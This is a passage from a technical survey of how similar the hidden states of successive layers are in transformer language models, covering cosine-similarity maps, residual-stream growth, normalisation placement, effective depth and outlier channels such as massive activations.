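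Ranking layers by BI always produces a lowest-scoring group, even in a model whose layers all change the vector a great deal. A threshold can leave the group empty, but it can also give nearly identical layers different labels. With a cosine threshold of 0.94, which corresponds to a turn of 20 degrees, a model whose plateau was at 0.93, or 21.6 degrees, would have no idle layers. Qwen2 could therefore have a fairly flat stretch slightly below the threshold even though it has no idle layers. "Idle" is also an interpretation, since the measurement establishes only that the last token's vector turns by less than 20 degrees per layer.

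In LLaDA, a diffusion model that produces text by repeatedly refining a whole passage, the plateau of similar layers lies early in the stack rather than in its upper half, according to *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026).

### Local and spread-out similarity

Adjacent layers are similar in nearly all of these models, but the models differ in how many layers the similarity extends across. Yun and colleagues made full cosine similarity maps for five models released in 2024 and 2025: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They did not rescale the rows, so values can be compared across a whole map.

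Yun and colleagues also plotted how similarity falls with the distance between layers. For each distance, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of layers that far apart, and they divided the distance by the model's depth so that a 32-layer and a 40-layer model share one axis. Similarity fell faster in Llama, OLMo and Mistral, where layers mainly resemble others at a similar depth, a pattern they call localised. In the two Qwen models, layers far apart also remained fairly similar, a pattern they call globally distributed.

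To put a number on the difference, they define the Representation Locality Score (RLS). It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average cosine over all pairs of different layers:

$$\text{RLS} = -\log_2 \left( \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} S_{ij} \right)$$

Here *N* is the number of layers and $S_{ij}$ is the average cosine between the inputs of layers *i* and *j*. A score of 0 would mean that all layers had identical directions, and each increase of 1 halves the average cosine. Raising 2 to the power of minus the score recovers the average:

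| Model | Layers | RLS | Mean cosine between layers | Angle with that cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.149 | 0.45 | 63° |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 0.941 | 0.52 | 59° |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40 | 0.926 | 0.53 | 58° |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.685 | 0.62 | 52° |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 0.644 | 0.64 | 50° |

The average cosine in Qwen3-14B is about 40% higher than in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-14B's average still corresponds to an angle of 50 degrees, so two of its layers picked at random tend to have clearly different states. The average mostly reflects pairs of distant layers. In a model with 32 layers, only 31 of the 496 pairs are adjacent, and the layers in a pair are 11 apart on average. A model can therefore have a low average even when neighbouring layers are very similar, as they are in the upper layers of Llama.

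Depth alone cannot explain the ranking, because Mistral-Nemo-12B and Qwen3-14B both have 40 layers but their means are 0.53 and 0.64. The two Qwen models, with 36 and 40 layers, have similar means. The ranking seems to follow model family, although five models from four families are a small sample. Yun and colleagues do not know the cause. They list normalisation, the scaling of updates, the ratio of depth to width and the pretraining recipe as candidates, and note that separating their effects would take controlled pretraining experiments.

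Despite its name, the score depends only on the average cosine, so it does not measure locality directly. Suppose a model has four layers. In one version, the inputs of layers 1 and 2 are identical, those of layers 3 and 4 are identical, and the two pairs are at right angles. Two of the six cosines are 1 and four are 0, so the mean is 1/3. In another version, all six cosines are 1/3. Both versions score 1.58, although only the first has blocks in its map. Yun and colleagues say that the score is only a summary of the map, and use the full map to group layers. The fading curves are better evidence that similarity in Llama is local.

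The score also depends on which states the map includes. The toy model scores 0.58 with all six states, but it would score 0.36 if the map left out the last layer's output, as the maps of Yun and colleagues do. The effect is smaller in a deep model, where each state is in a smaller share of the pairs, but scores are comparable only between maps made the same way.

Blocks also appear with a measure that does not compare a token's vector directly between layers. Within each layer, Sakajo and colleagues link every token to the earlier token whose hidden state is closest in L2 distance, then count how many links differ between two layers. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the resulting map has bright squares along the diagonal, each covering a group of neighbouring layers. Sakajo and colleagues call these squares islands too, but they occur at several depths,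 unlike the shallow islands in the older Qwen models.

Qwen2.5-7B has such islands as well. This is compatible with the spread-out cosines that Yun and colleagues found, because they studied Qwen3 and measured a different property. Layers can keep a vector's overall direction similar across much of the stack while changing which tokens lie closest together. A label such as "local" or "global" therefore describes a particular model under a particular measure.

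### Does similarity grow with model size?

Early evidence suggested that larger models have more similar layers. In *Deja Vu*'s plots, the cosine similarity between adjacent layers was higher in the larger OPT models. This comparison usefully stays within one model family, but it covers only adjacent layers.

In *FoldGPT*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) also looked at runs of layers in LLaMA-2-7B, Gemma-2B and TinyLLaMA-1.1B. They plotted two curves for each model. The first shows the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output. The second shows the cosine similarity between the input at a fixed starting layer and the output of each later layer, which measures how far the vector has turned in total.

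Most middle layers had a cosine above 0.9 between their input and output. In LLaMA-2-7B and Gemma-2B, the cosine with the vector at the start of a run also stayed above 0.8 over several consecutive layers. In TinyLLaMA-1.1B, it could fall below 0.8 after only two layers. Liu and colleagues concluded that similarity across groups of layers shrinks as models get smaller.

When adjacent layers have a similarity of 0.9, the multiplication rule predicts that similarity stays above 0.8 for about two layers, since 0.9 squared is 0.81 and 0.9 cubed is 0.73. A much longer run requires layers that turn the vector less, or whose turns partly cancel. A modest difference between single layers can thus become a large difference in run length, so counting layers above a threshold exaggerates the contrast between models.

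The bigger weakness of the comparison is that the three models come from different developers and differ in training data and design as well as size. Newer results show no simple trend with size. Llama-3.1-8B is slightly larger than OLMo-3-7B but has a lower mean cosine, and within Qwen3 the mean rose only from 0.62 at 8 billion parameters to 0.64 at 14 billion.

Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, offer a broader check, with 13 models from 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. They computed a cosine map for each model from 512 texts of 128 tokens. An algorithm then grouped similar layers, whether or not they were neighbours, into half as many clusters as the model had layers. If similarity were spread evenly, each cluster would contain about two layers. In four small models, a single cluster took in about half of the network:

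| Model | Layers in the largest cluster | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15 of 28 | 54% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 of 26 | 46% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 21 of 36 | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18 of 36 | 50% |

In the other nine models, the largest cluster contained at most 22% of the layers. These nine included all six models with 7 billion parameters or more, but also three small ones, StableLM-2-1.6B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Within Qwen3, the largest cluster's share of the layers fell from 54% at 1.7 billion parameters to about 18% at 14 billion. If a large cluster indicates widespread similarity, this is the opposite of the trend Liu and colleagues reported.

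A large cluster, however, means that the algorithm found few boundaries between groups in that part of the map, not necessarily that the cosines there are high. Usama and Jung also computed the cosines from vectors averaged over each text, which can hide changes to individual tokens. They suspect that a few positions in the text dominate the cosine in the four models and blur the blocks. Their CKA maps of the same models separated into smaller groups, with no cluster containing more than 29% of the layers.

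The size comparisons support only a narrow claim about adjacent layers in OPT. Models of about the same size, such as Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, can have very different similarity maps, so the comparisons don't show that small models generally have less similar layers.

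## How much similarity does the residual connection produce by itself?

Each layer of a pre-norm model adds an update to its input, so its input and output resemble each other whether or not the layer does anything useful. Before treating a similarity map as evidence of redundancy, we need to know how similar the layers would be if each one did something new.

### How far an update turns the hidden state

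Take a token's hidden state *x* at depth *i*, and let *u* be the sum of all the updates that the layers add between depths *i* and *j*. Write *r* for the length of *u* divided by the length of *x*, and *a* for the angle between them. Then

$$x \cdot (x+u) = \|x\|^2 (1 + r\cos a), \qquad \|x+u\|^2 = \|x\|^2(1 + 2r\cos a + r^2)$$

Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two states gives the cosine between them:

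$$\cos(x, x+u) = \frac{1 + r\cos a}{\sqrt{1 + 2r\cos a + r^2}}$$

When *r* is small, the angle between the states is about *r* sin *a*, so

$$1 - \cos(x, x+u) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^2 \sin^2 a$$

The part of the update along the stream, *r* cos *a*, changes the stream's length, and the part at right angles, *r* sin *a*, changes its direction. When *r* is small, the cosine between the stream before and after the update drops by at most about *r*²/2, so an update a tenth as long as the stream leaves the cosine at about 0.995 or higher, whatever the update's direction.

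### A baseline with no redundancy

Now suppose that every update points in a new direction, at right angles to the embedding and to all earlier updates. This is not a strange assumption in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. No layer in such a network repeats or undoes the work of another. Since cos *a* is zero for every pair of depths, the formula reduces to a ratio of lengths:

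$$\cos(x^{(i)}, x^{(j)}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}} = \frac{\|x^{(i)}\|}{\|x^{(j)}\|}$$

Suppose the embedding and all the updates are perpendicular and have the same length. Counting layers from 1, the input to layer *i* is then the sum of *i* of these vectors. Its length is proportional to √*i*, so the cosine between the inputs to layers *i* and *j* is √(*i*/*j*) for *i* ≤ *j*. This is 0.71 for layers 1 and 2, and 0.98 for layers 30 and 31. A similarity map of this network would have dark early rows and a bright region of deep layers, much like the maps of Llama-2.

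The average similarity over all pairs of layers in a 32-layer stack is about 0.67. Yun and colleagues measured averages from 0.45 to 0.64 in their five models, so the network without any redundancy has a higher average than all of them.

This baseline is only an illustration, and its values depend on how fast the stream grows. If the length instead grows by a constant factor *g* per layer, the cosine between layers *i* and *j* is $g^{-(j-i)}$, which depends only on how far apart they are:

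| Growth of the stream | Layers 1 and 2 | Layers 30 and 31 | Layers 1 and 32 | Mean over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal updates | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 2% per layer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 5% per layer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 10% per layer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

An average cosine can therefore take almost any value without redundancy. Llama-3.1-8B's average of 0.45, for example, could come from perpendicular updates that lengthen the stream by about 9.5% per layer. Such updates are not small, since a perpendicular update must be 32% as long as the stream to lengthen it by even 5%.

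For a real model, the better comparison uses the model's own lengths. Without assuming anything about the angle,

$$\cos(x^{(i)}, x^{(j)}) = \frac{\|x^{(i)}\|}{\|x^{(j)}\|}\,(1 + r\cos a)$$

For each token, dividing the measured cosine by the ratio of lengths leaves 1 + *r* cos *a*. The result is above 1 if the layers in between strengthened what the stream already held, and below 1 if they partly cancelled it. Computing a similarity map already requires the squared lengths, so this takes no extra forward passes. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) derives the equivalent baseline for CKA, which is *i*/*j* for equal updates.

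### Why hidden states grow longer with depth

In a pre-norm model, an update can shorten the residual stream only if it points against the stream. Csordás and colleagues explain that, at random initialisation, every attention or MLP step has the same expected output length because its input is normalised. These outputs point in unrelated directions, so the stream's length grows with the square root of depth as they are added.

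Men and colleagues turn this into an argument about similarity. They start from an earlier result that the expected squared length after *L* layers, at initialisation, lies between (1 + *L*/2)*d* and (1 + 3*L*/2)*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates. The length of the update does not grow with *L*. It follows that the cosine between a layer's input and output is at least

$$\Theta\left(\sqrt{\frac{L}{L+1}}\right) - O\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{L+1}}\right)$$

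where Θ and O leave out constant factors. The first term has the same form as the equal-update baseline. The second covers the worst case, an update that points straight against the stream. Both terms push the cosine towards 1 as *L* grows, whatever the layers compute.

Training could change this if later layers learned larger weights, but most developers train with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Csordás and colleagues found that the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B grows rapidly with depth, while the attention and MLP outputs grow more slowly.

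Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, calculate how fast the variance of a hidden state's entries can grow, assuming that the states and weights are independent and normally distributed. If the entries have mean zero, this variance is the squared length divided by *d*. They find that it grows at least linearly and at most exponentially, which correspond to equal updates and constant-factor growth in the table above. They describe the growth as exponential in their summary, but that is only the upper limit. The formula behind that limit multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/σ at each layer, where σ is the current standard deviation. This adds about one half to σ per layer, so the variance grows with the square of depth rather than exponentially.

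Growth of the residual stream biases L2 distance and cosine similarity in opposite ways. Suppose perpendicular updates lengthen the stream by 5% per layer. Every layer then turns the vector by 18 degrees, but the update of layer 31 is 4.3 times as long as that of layer 1, so L2 distance makes the deep layer look far more active. If all updates instead have the same length, L2 distance treats the layers equally, but the cosine-based Block Influence (BI) falls from 0.29 for layer 1 to 0.016 for layer 30, which makes the deep layer look nearly inactive.

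*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) notes that the growing mean and variance of hidden states can also destabilise the training of very deep pre-norm models.

### When is it safe to ignore length?

The argument for using cosine similarity is that the model normalises the residual stream before each step. With RMSNorm, attention, the MLP and the final read-out depend only on the stream's direction.

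The model adds each update to the unnormalised residual stream. If a layer only doubled the stream's length, a cosine measure would score that layer as idle, yet deleting it would double the size of every later update relative to the stream.

Models that use LayerNorm have a further mismatch, because LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries. Adding 1 to each entry of (1, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, 1). The cosine between these vectors is 0.63, but LayerNorm maps both to the same vector, so every later layer would receive the same input from either. Learned gains can instead make vectors with a high cosine differ more after normalization, by magnifying a coordinate that barely affects the cosine.

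Length also affects how strongly a layer responds to changes in its input. *Mix-LN* (Li, Yin and Liu, 2024) shows that the derivative of layer normalisation is roughly 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the entries. When σ is 10, a given disturbance to the stream moves the normalised vector only a tenth as far as when σ is 1. Two deep states with a cosine of 0.98 may be far apart in L2 distance and still give later layers almost the same input.

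### Pre-norm and post-norm

A post-norm layer outputs Norm(*x* + *f*(*x*)), which resets the stream's length at every layer. If the updates stay the same size, *r* is constant with depth, and the expected similarity is the same as under constant-factor growth. The expected cosine between adjacent layers is then the same at every depth and does not rise towards 1.

Men and colleagues trained a pre-norm and a post-norm model, each with 32 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, and tracked the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output during training. Similarity tended to be higher in the pre-norm model. They planned to use 200 billion tokens, but the post-norm model diverged after about 26 billion, so the comparison covers only about the first eighth of the planned run.

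Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with two Llama-style models of 130 million parameters, trained on C4 and differing only in normalisation. In the pre-norm model, the angular distance between layers shrank gradually with depth. In the post-norm model, the early layers were the most similar, particularly the first three, and later layers became increasingly distinct. Larger models showed the same contrast. In Llama-2-7B, the layers from about 20 to 30 were extremely similar to their neighbours, while in BERT-Large, a post-norm model, layers in the first half of the stack were more similar than those in the second.

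The baseline predicts equal similarity at all depths, so the residual connection alone doesn't explain the post-norm result. Li and colleagues attribute that result to gradients, which determine how each weight changes during training. In a post-norm model, the gradient passes through every normalisation on its way to the early layers, and each one multiplies it by roughly 1/σ. Since σ is usually above 1, the gradient shrinks and the early layers learn little. At the start of training, the post-norm model had large gradients in its deep layers and nearly vanishing ones in its early layers, while the pre-norm model had the reverse.

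Post-norm makes training unstable, so switching to it is not a simple remedy for similar layers. At 130 million parameters, perplexities were close, with 26.95 for post-norm and 26.78 for pre-norm. At 250 million, the post-norm model failed to train and reached a perplexity of 1,409, against 21.92 for pre-norm. *Mix-LN* therefore uses post-norm in the first quarter of the layers and pre-norm in the rest, which gave perplexities of 26.07 at 130 million parameters and 21.39 at 250 million.

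### The curse of depth

Sun and colleagues use the name "curse of depth" for the finding that deep layers in pre-norm models contribute less than early ones. They explain it with the derivative of a pre-norm step, which is

$$\frac{\partial\,(x + f(\text{Norm}(x)))}{\partial x} = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\text{Norm}(x)} \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{Norm}(x)}{\partial x}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The last factor is roughly 1/σ, so it shrinks as the stream grows. In a deep layer the derivative is close to *I*, and the layer passes small changes in its input straight through. They argue that such layers barely learn. In Llama-2-7B, they averaged this derivative over tokens and found that it came close to the identity matrix in the deeper layers.

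A derivative near the identity means that the update hardly depends on the exact input, but the update need not be near zero. A layer that always added the same useful vector would have exactly the identity as its derivative, and deleting it could still ruin the prediction.

Sun and colleagues also measured angular distances on 256,000 tokens from C4. In DeepSeek-7B the distance fell below 0.2 after layer 18. In Qwen3-8B nearly half of the layers were within 0.2 of the preceding layer, and in Llama-2-13B the distance approached zero over the last third of the stack. An angular distance of 0.2 is a 36-degree turn, and an update perpendicular to the residual stream must be 73% as long as the stream to produce it. So only the Llama-2-13B result suggests that some layers barely change the stream's direction.

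Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. This slows the growth of the stream, and they report lower training loss at every size they tried from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. But it should not lower the cosine similarity at first. If the deep updates shrink in proportion to 1/√ℓ, BI for layer 30 of the equal-update baseline falls from 0.016 to about 0.003, so any increase in what deep layers do must come from training.

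*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) later applied several measures of depth use and found no benefit from LayerNorm Scaling over an ordinary pre-norm model. The method seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers instead.

The effect limits how deep a model can usefully be. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared designs at up to 512 layers. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, post-norm models diverged at 192 layers and above, and pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512. A modified post-norm design called KEEL may do better. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, trained it at more than 1,000 layers and report lower perplexity than pre-norm at every depth they tested from 64 layers up.

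### Designs that change the stream

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, compared ten designs under one training recipe and drew angular-distance maps for most of them. Their main models had about 400 million parameters each, so those with more layers were narrower. This table shows how some of the designs compute the next state and what their maps looked like:

| Design | Next state | Angular-distance map |
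|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | $x + f(\text{Norm}(x))$ | Smooth, similar deep layers |
| Sandwich norm | $x + \text{Norm}(f(\text{Norm}(x)))$ | Smooth, similar deep layers |
| KEEL | $\text{Norm}(\alpha x + f(\text{Norm}(x)))$ | Smooth, similar deep layers |
| Hyper-connections | Several streams, mixed by a learned matrix, plus the update | Larger distances, irregular |
| Constrained hyper-connections (mHC) | The same, with mixing close to averaging | Moderately irregular |
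| Full attention residuals | Weighted average of all earlier outputs | Larger distances, irregular |
| Block attention residuals | Weighted average of block totals | Smooth within blocks, with jumps between them |

Changing only the normalisation left the maps looking much like those of pre-norm models. The baseline predicts this for sandwich norm, because normalising each update fixes its length, apart from a learned gain, and so produces the equal-update case.

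Hyper-connections and attention residuals changed the maps more, but these designs also change what the measure compares. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the rule for full attention residuals. The input to layer ℓ is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{\ell,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{\ell,i} = \text{softmax}_i\left(q_{\ell-1} \cdot \text{Norm}(v_i)\right)$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers, and $q_{\ell-1}$ is a learned vector specific to the layer. Here a "layer" is a single attention or MLP step. With equal weights, this input points in the same direction as a pre-norm stream. The extra distance therefore comes from unequal weights.

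Suppose three earlier outputs are perpendicular to each other. If one step reads only the first output and the next reads only the third, the cosine between their inputs is 0, even if the step between those inputs wrote nothing. In a model whose steps can read different earlier outputs, a large distance may therefore reflect a change in what the steps read rather than how much a layer contributed.

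A small distance can mislead too. In the 32-layer model with block attention residuals, Wang and colleagues found that the first eight layers gave almost no weight to the outputs accumulated so far and kept taking their input from the embedding. Their inputs were similar because the model barely used their updates. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a large model with block attention residuals that normalises the outputs before calculating the weights, so that long vectors don't automatically get more weight. The model then applies a learned scale, which can bring some of that effect back.

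For hyper-connections, Wang and colleagues joined the four streams into one long vector before measuring the angle, so the result mixes the layer's update with the effect of the mixing matrix. In mHC, the mixing matrices are close to averages, so repeated mixing makes the streams alike. The effective rank, roughly the number of independent streams that survive the whole stack, was 1.44 to 1.65 out of a possible 4, compared with 2.53 to 2.81 for unconstrained hyper-connections.

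Some of the new designs also do better in tests that do not rely on similarity. When Wang and colleagues moved parameters from width to depth, going from 16 to 32 layers, the validation loss of pre-norm models rose from 2.759 to 2.782. With hyper-connections it fell from 2.729 to 2.699, and with full attention residuals from 2.751 to 2.718. They also swapped pairs of layers in the last three quarters of the 32-layer models. The loss changed by more than 15% for about 8% of pairs in the pre-norm model, 35% with hyper-connections and 46% with full attention residuals. The designs with larger angular distances therefore also have layers that are harder to swap, which the maps alone could not establish.

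### Comparing each update with the stream

In ordinary pre-norm models, researchers can remove much of the residual connection's effect by studying the updates directly. Csordás and colleagues measure the relative size of a layer's update, which is *r* in the formula above, and the cosine between the update and the stream it joins, which is cos *a*:

$$r = \frac{\|f_\ell(x^{(\ell)})\|}{\|x^{(\ell)}\|}, \qquad \cos a = \cos\left(f_\ell(x^{(\ell)}),\, x^{(\ell)}\right)$$

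A cosine near zero between a layer's update and the residual stream can be read as a sign that the layer writes something new, a negative one as erasing, and a positive one as strengthening what is already there. The cosine between adjacent hidden states barely shows this difference. Suppose two layers each add an update that is 30% as long as the stream, one at 80 degrees to it and the other at 100 degrees. The first strengthens the stream and the second weakens it, but the cosines between their inputs and outputs are 0.963 and 0.955.

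*Delta Attention Residuals* uses the same distinction to choose what later layers should read. It finds that accumulated hidden states are highly redundant but the updates to them are diverse. When later layers attend to the updates instead of the accumulated states, they concentrate on a few updates, and the largest attention weight is around 0.6.

Csordás and colleagues applied both measures to Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten problems from GSM8K. The cosine between adjacent hidden states was often close to 1 throughout the model, but the cosine between the updates and the stream changed with depth. It was near zero in the first layer, which the researchers attribute to the layer gathering context from neighbouring tokens. It was then mostly positive for a short phase and mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and it turned positive around the middle.

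The relative size of the updates, *r*, was fairly steady in the first half of the layers, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. In the baseline, where all updates are the same size, *r* shrinks smoothly as 1/√*i*, so the steady first half suggests that training made the early updates grow along with the stream. The residual connection does not explain the sudden drop either. In the second half, positive cosines push similarity above the baseline, so the high similarity there comes partly from the layers themselves.

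If a layer erases one feature and writes another in the same update, the cosine combines the two effects, and Csordás and colleagues warn that the new feature won't show up. The relative sizes *r* cos *a* and *r* sin *a* together are more informative, because they separate the change along the stream from the change perpendicular to it. Models also seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap, and a small negative cosine doesn't prove that a layer erased any particular feature.

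### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

A layer can add a new vector that no later layer uses. To find out, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once normally and once without layer *s*, and measured how much the update of each later layer ℓ changed:

$$\frac{\|f_\ell(x^{(\ell)}) - f_\ell(\bar{x}^{(\ell)})\|}{\|f_\ell(x^{(\ell)})\|}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the hidden state in the run without layer *s*. They took the largest change over all tokens and prompts, because a late layer may matter only rarely.

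Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the updates made by later layers a good deal, much more than skipping one in the second half did. The late layers still mattered about as much as the early ones for the prediction at the current token. However, skipping a layer in the second half only for earlier tokens had almost no effect on the tokens that followed, except for a few layers near the top.

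They conclude that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate hidden state to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. From around the middle of the network, this prediction moved rapidly towards the final one, which supports their conclusion.

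Qwen 3 only partly fits this account. The 8B and 14B models behaved much like Llama in the skipping experiments, although the relative size of their later updates stayed steadier than Llama's. The 32B model used all its layers, and its late layers mattered more than its early ones. Its early layers seemed to work independently, and information from earlier tokens began to combine only around layer 40.

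Csordás and colleagues also tested whether larger models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. They trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B and measured how well the smaller model's hidden states predicted the larger one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

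This evidence comes from one pair of models. Both start from the same vocabulary and end by predicting over it, so we would expect their first layers to match each other, and their last layers too, even if the steps in between differed. The finding also has to be consistent with deeper models performing better. Across 132 models on a public leaderboard, depth predicted performance even after the researchers controlled for the widths of the hidden states and MLPs.

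### Effective depth in larger and reasoning models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) quantify these observations in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* They define effective depth as the layer at which the cosine between the updates and the residual stream changes from negative to positive, and also report it as a share of all layers. They tested Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. The reasoning versions were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before answering.

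On GSM8K, the sign changed at these shares of the total depth:

| Size | Layers | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The base models at the two smaller sizes are versions trained for mathematics. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models have more effective layers, but that these make up about the same share of the total, and that reasoning models do not use more depth per token. They suggest that reasoning models improve by working through longer texts instead. The table supports the claim about reasoning models better than the claim about size, since the base models' scores range from 0.43 to 0.73. Most of this spread comes from the 7B base model's score on GSM8K. The same model scored 0.61 on both of the other tasks.

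Those tasks were HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. The 32B reasoning model's sign change came at layer 42 on HellaSwag and GSM8K and at layer 46 on AIME, so problem difficulty seems to have little effect on where it occurs. Csordás and colleagues had also found no link between the depth a model used and either the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of steps in multi-step questions.

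*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested five model families on a task about relations and found some signs that depth use does adapt to difficulty. The evidence was strongest in models trained under a less constrained regime, which reached plausible predictions in earlier layers on easier tasks.

The choice of definition changes the effective depth more than most of these comparisons do. Hu and colleagues also used the logit lens to define effective depth as the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction drops below half its maximum, and as the layer where the top five predicted tokens first overlap the final five by more than 0.3. For the 14B base model on GSM8K, the sign change gives layer 30 out of 48, the KL divergence gives layer 40, and the overlap gives layer 45. The KL criterion can also fail outright. It put the effective depth of the 1.5B reasoning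 model at layer 1 on GSM8K, but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

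## How do outlier channels and the choice of text change the result?

Growth of the residual stream can hold the cosine between layers near 1. An outlier channel, a coordinate whose values are far larger than the others, can do the same if its value stays about the same from layer to layer.

### How one coordinate can hide a change

Suppose a hidden state has 101 coordinates. The first is 100, and the other hundred are each 1 or −1, so together they have a length of 10. A run of layers leaves the first coordinate unchanged and rotates the other hundred into a perpendicular vector of the same length. The dot product of the two states is 100² + 0 = 10,000 and each has a squared length of 10,100, so their cosine is 0.990. Without the first coordinate, it would be 0. Even if the layers flipped the sign of all hundred small coordinates, the cosine of the full vectors would be 0.980.

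More generally, suppose the large coordinate holds a share *s* of the squared length both before and after, and let *c* be the cosine between the remaining coordinates. Then

$$1 - \cos(x, y) = (1 - s)(1 - c)$$

BI averages the left-hand side, so the outlier channel multiplies BI by 1 − *s*, here reducing it about a hundredfold. Outlier channels appear and fade with depth, so they can also change the ranking of layers, which would stay the same if *s* were constant. For example, a layer that rotated the vector of small coordinates by 90 degrees while *s* was 0.99 would have a BI of 0.01. A layer with no outlier that rotated its whole vector by only 11.5 degrees would have a BI of 0.02, so deleting the layer with the lower BI would remove the first one.

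A coordinate with the same value in both vectors does not change the plain L2 distance between them. In the example, that distance is 14.1 with or without the outlier, but adding the outlier lowers the relative L2 distance from 1.41 to 0.14.

The distortion partly reflects what the model itself does, because the model normalises the same vector. RMSNorm divides by 10 here, so the next layer receives the small coordinates at a tenth of their size. Whether they still matter depends on the learned gains and weights that multiply them.

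### Rogue dimensions and massive activations

Researchers first studied this problem by comparing different tokens within one layer. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one contribution per coordinate:

$$CC_i(u, v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad \sum_i CC_i(u, v) = \cos(u, v)$$

One study averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four models with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. A few coordinates, called "rogue dimensions", accounted for most of the similarity. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for about 99% of it. GPT-2 has a similar problem with whole sentences, where random pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0.996, according to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026).

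A large constant coordinate would add the same amount to every pair's cosine similarity and leave the ranking of pairs unchanged. To test whether the top coordinate behaved this way, Timkey and van Schijndel removed it and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In the last layer of XLNet, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. The researchers also set single coordinates to zero and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that affected the predictions most.

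The formula also applies to comparisons of one token at two depths, as in a similarity map, but there a constant coordinate is enough to distort the result.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a rarer kind of outlier, the massive activation, which is a huge value in one coordinate of one token. In Llama-2-7B the largest is about 2,600, while the median size of all activations is 0.2, and a short text has at most four massive activations. They occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Earlier work had defined outlier features as coordinates that are large across many tokens. Llama-2-7B has ten of these, and they don't include coordinates 1415 or 2533.

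The outlier values appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, so the vector of a token that carries them barely changes direction across those layers. Suppose a token's vector has values of 2,600 and −1,500 in two coordinates and a typical size of 0.5 in the other 4,094. Reversing the signs of all 4,094 would still leave a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the original vector.

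Such constant values can still be essential. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four values to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.47 to infinity. Replacing the values with their average over many texts left perplexity at 5.47, so the model gets no information about the text from them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the values to one MLP, where a single input channel, in a position fixed for each model, controls whether they emerge.

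### LLaDA-8B and channel 3848

LLaDA-8B, the diffusion model whose similar layers lie early in the stack, was trained to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next one. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026) compared it with Llama-3.1-8B, which has a nearly identical architecture, by running 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from C4 through both models. For LLaDA, they masked a random share of the tokens to imitate half-finished output, but this barely changed the similarity maps.

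In the first half of LLaDA's layers, channel 3848 is by far the largest at every position in the text, up to five times as large as the next. In Llama, the five largest channels are similar in size, and which one is largest changes at almost every layer.

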